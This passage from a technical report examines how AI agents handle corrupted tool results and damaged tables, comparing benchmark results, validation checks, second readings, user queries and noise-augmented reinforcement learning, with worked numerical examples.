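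Nine in ten of the faults are explicit errors, such as timeouts, server errors and rate limits. The others are incomplete, malformed or empty responses, which affect an estimated one call in 500. None of the seven fault types replaces a value with a plausible wrong one. One agent still scored only 0.62, a bigger loss than so few faults would normally cause. It may make many more calls than the others, or its runs may have differed in some other way.

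An agent with a high HAL score can therefore still do much worse when content is corrupted. Retrying after a timeout usually gets the right data, but rereading a table with swapped labels gets the same wrong labels. Explicit errors can also do harm, and in *AgentNoiseBench* complete tool failures did more damage than any other kind of tool noise, cutting the average score to 0.31. HAL's automatic retries probably account for much of the difference between the two benchmarks.

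Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only a limited range of disruptions. Older HAL results also can't show how damaged spreadsheets affect the agent, because a missing software component made it fail every task with an .xlsx file, according to the change log of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Since the agent already failed these tasks with clean spreadsheets, damaging the files could not lower its score. The final version fixed the fault.

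### Checks on tables

In AgentPerturb's task about the value of an acquisition, the agent's notes lacked the market's valuation of the buyer, 17.1 times its earnings. The buyer was paying 4.5 times the target's earnings of $466 million, so the right answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million. In one failed run, the agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million. The agent could have asked the user for the missing figure or found it in a slide deck, where it appeared twice. A program that checked for missing inputs could also have stopped the calculation.

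For a parsed table, such a program can check headers, ranges, units and totals. In the table with three divisions, a total check would catch West's 27 misread as 21, and a range check would catch 27,000. A unit check would catch a figure in euros only if the table recorded each cell's currency.

The nearest measurements come from other kinds of data. In tool-use tasks, for example, Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector flagged about 80% of the silent faults. But in Zhang and colleagues' damaged tables, marking the errors helped far less than correcting them, so a check is probably most useful when it leads to a step that can restore the right value.

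The check takes almost no computation, so false alarms are likely to be its main drawback. None of these studies reports a false-alarm rate for header, range, unit and total checks on an agent's tables. If 20 of 1,000 tables are damaged, a check that catches 80% of the damaged ones and flags 5% of the sound ones would raise 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Those 49 may be acceptable if each alarm makes the agent read the file again, but they are harder to justify if each one interrupts an employee.

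### Reading the original again

Going back to the source gained Roh and Han's agents about 15 to 20 points on questions they had first answered without opening a passage. Those agents searched collections of text, so the gain from reopening a spreadsheet or scan could be quite different. In SSCBench, a cue to reread the booking made agents much more likely to do so, which suggests that a small interface change may be enough to get agents to recheck a source.

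The second reading must be able to give a different result. A parser with a consistent bug will swap the labels again, so the agent needs to use another parser or look at the page directly. Suppose two OCR programs each misread the amount on 2% of invoices, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 4% of invoices, which then need a third reading or a person. Both will be wrong on only 0.04%. Errors on a smudged page are unlikely to be independent, so both programs would be wrong more often than that.

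Roh and Han's gain measures benefit, but none of these studies measures the extra cost of a second reading of damaged files, or how often it replaces a correct value with a wrong one.

Asking an agent to criticise its own work is a poor way to repair it. Gupta's self-critical agent made an average of 1.8 extra tool calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for the simpler agent, and recovered from a smaller share of faults. The difference in recovery could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra calls helped.

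### Asking the user

Sometimes only the user has the information an agent needs. Removing part of the user's request was by far the most harmful change on Toolathlon, and checking files can't recover an instruction the user never gave. AgentPerturb gives agents credit for asking in such cases, but Xu and colleagues don't report how often agents asked or how much it helped. The other benchmarks don't measure how much asking helps, how long it takes or how many questions are unnecessary.

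A company can measure all three for its own agent by including clean tasks and tasks with missing information in the same test. It should count questions on the clean tasks as false alarms. If the agent will work overnight with nobody available to answer, the company should score any question as a refusal to finish.

### Training with noise

Training is the repair with the most direct evidence. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The model attempts each task 64 times, and up to half of the attempts include unclear user messages or faulty tool results. When the gap in success between clean and noisy attempts falls below 5 points, the noise becomes more frequent and more difficult.

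The table shows averages over six groups of tasks for Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model.

| Training | Clean | Noisy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| Reinforcement learning without noise | 35.9% | 27.5% | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning with noise | 37.7% | 32.1% | 15% |

Adding noise to the training raised scores by 4.7 points on noisy tasks and 1.8 on clean ones, compared with the same training without noise. The middle row is another example of why the clean score matters. Ordinary training raised the noisy score by 6 points but barely changed the relative drop, so someone who saw only the relative drop would think the training hadn't helped.

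The benefit depends on how the training introduces noise. In a test on delivery tasks with the smaller Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues added noise to every training attempt. The model scored 13.3% on noisy tasks, compared with 21.5% for the full method and 16.0% for training without noise.

After training with noise, Qwen3-8B made 11.4 tool calls instead of 13.7 on noisy retail tasks, but its replies became about twice as long. If reasoning tokens are counted separately from replies, total generated tokens rose by about 15% on noisy tasks and 24% on clean ones. The results don't include a count of false alarms, where the model questions correct inputs. Some may have occurred, but the higher scores on clean tasks make it unlikely that they did much harm.

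### Retesting with different faults

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on *AgentNoiseBench*. At least seven of its ten kinds of noise, such as contradictory requests and incomplete tool results, also appear in the training. The models may have become better at handling unreliable information in general, or may only have learned to handle those kinds. A test with swapped column labels or OCR errors would help show which.

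A simple check has the same problem. Checking that the divisions add up to the total catches any single wrong digit in the revenue table. But if the two year labels are swapped, each total moves with its column, so both columns still add up and the check misses the swap. A retest that uses only misread digits would therefore make the repaired agent look fully robust. Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector had the same weakness and missed more than half of the new faults that its kinds of rule didn't cover.

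Before designing the repair, researchers should therefore set aside some types of perturbation for the retest. These should differ in mechanism from the faults used to design the repair, not just in which digit is misread or how strongly an image is blurred, and some should arrive at a different point in the run. Wang and colleagues found that noise in the middle of a task did the most harm to most models, so a repair that works only on the first file may miss much of the problem. The retest should also include new tasks, in case the repair works only on the old ones, and clean inputs to measure false alarms.

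In this invented example, a company adds a total check and tests the agent before and after.

| | Clean inputs | Misread digits, used to design the check | Swapped labels, set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 50% | 45% |
| After | 78% | 74% | 46% |
| Change | −2 points | +24 points | +1 point |

If 5% of the company's tables have misread digits and 1% have swapped labels, the average change in accuracy is

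0.94 × (−2) + 0.05 × 24 + 0.01 × 1 = −0.67 points

The check makes the agent slightly less accurate overall, despite a gain of 24 points on the fault it was designed for. If the share of swapped labels stays at 1%, the check has no net effect on accuracy when about 7.6% of tables have misread digits. It could still be worth having below that level if the new failures it causes on clean tables are requests for help and the errors it prevents are wrong payments.
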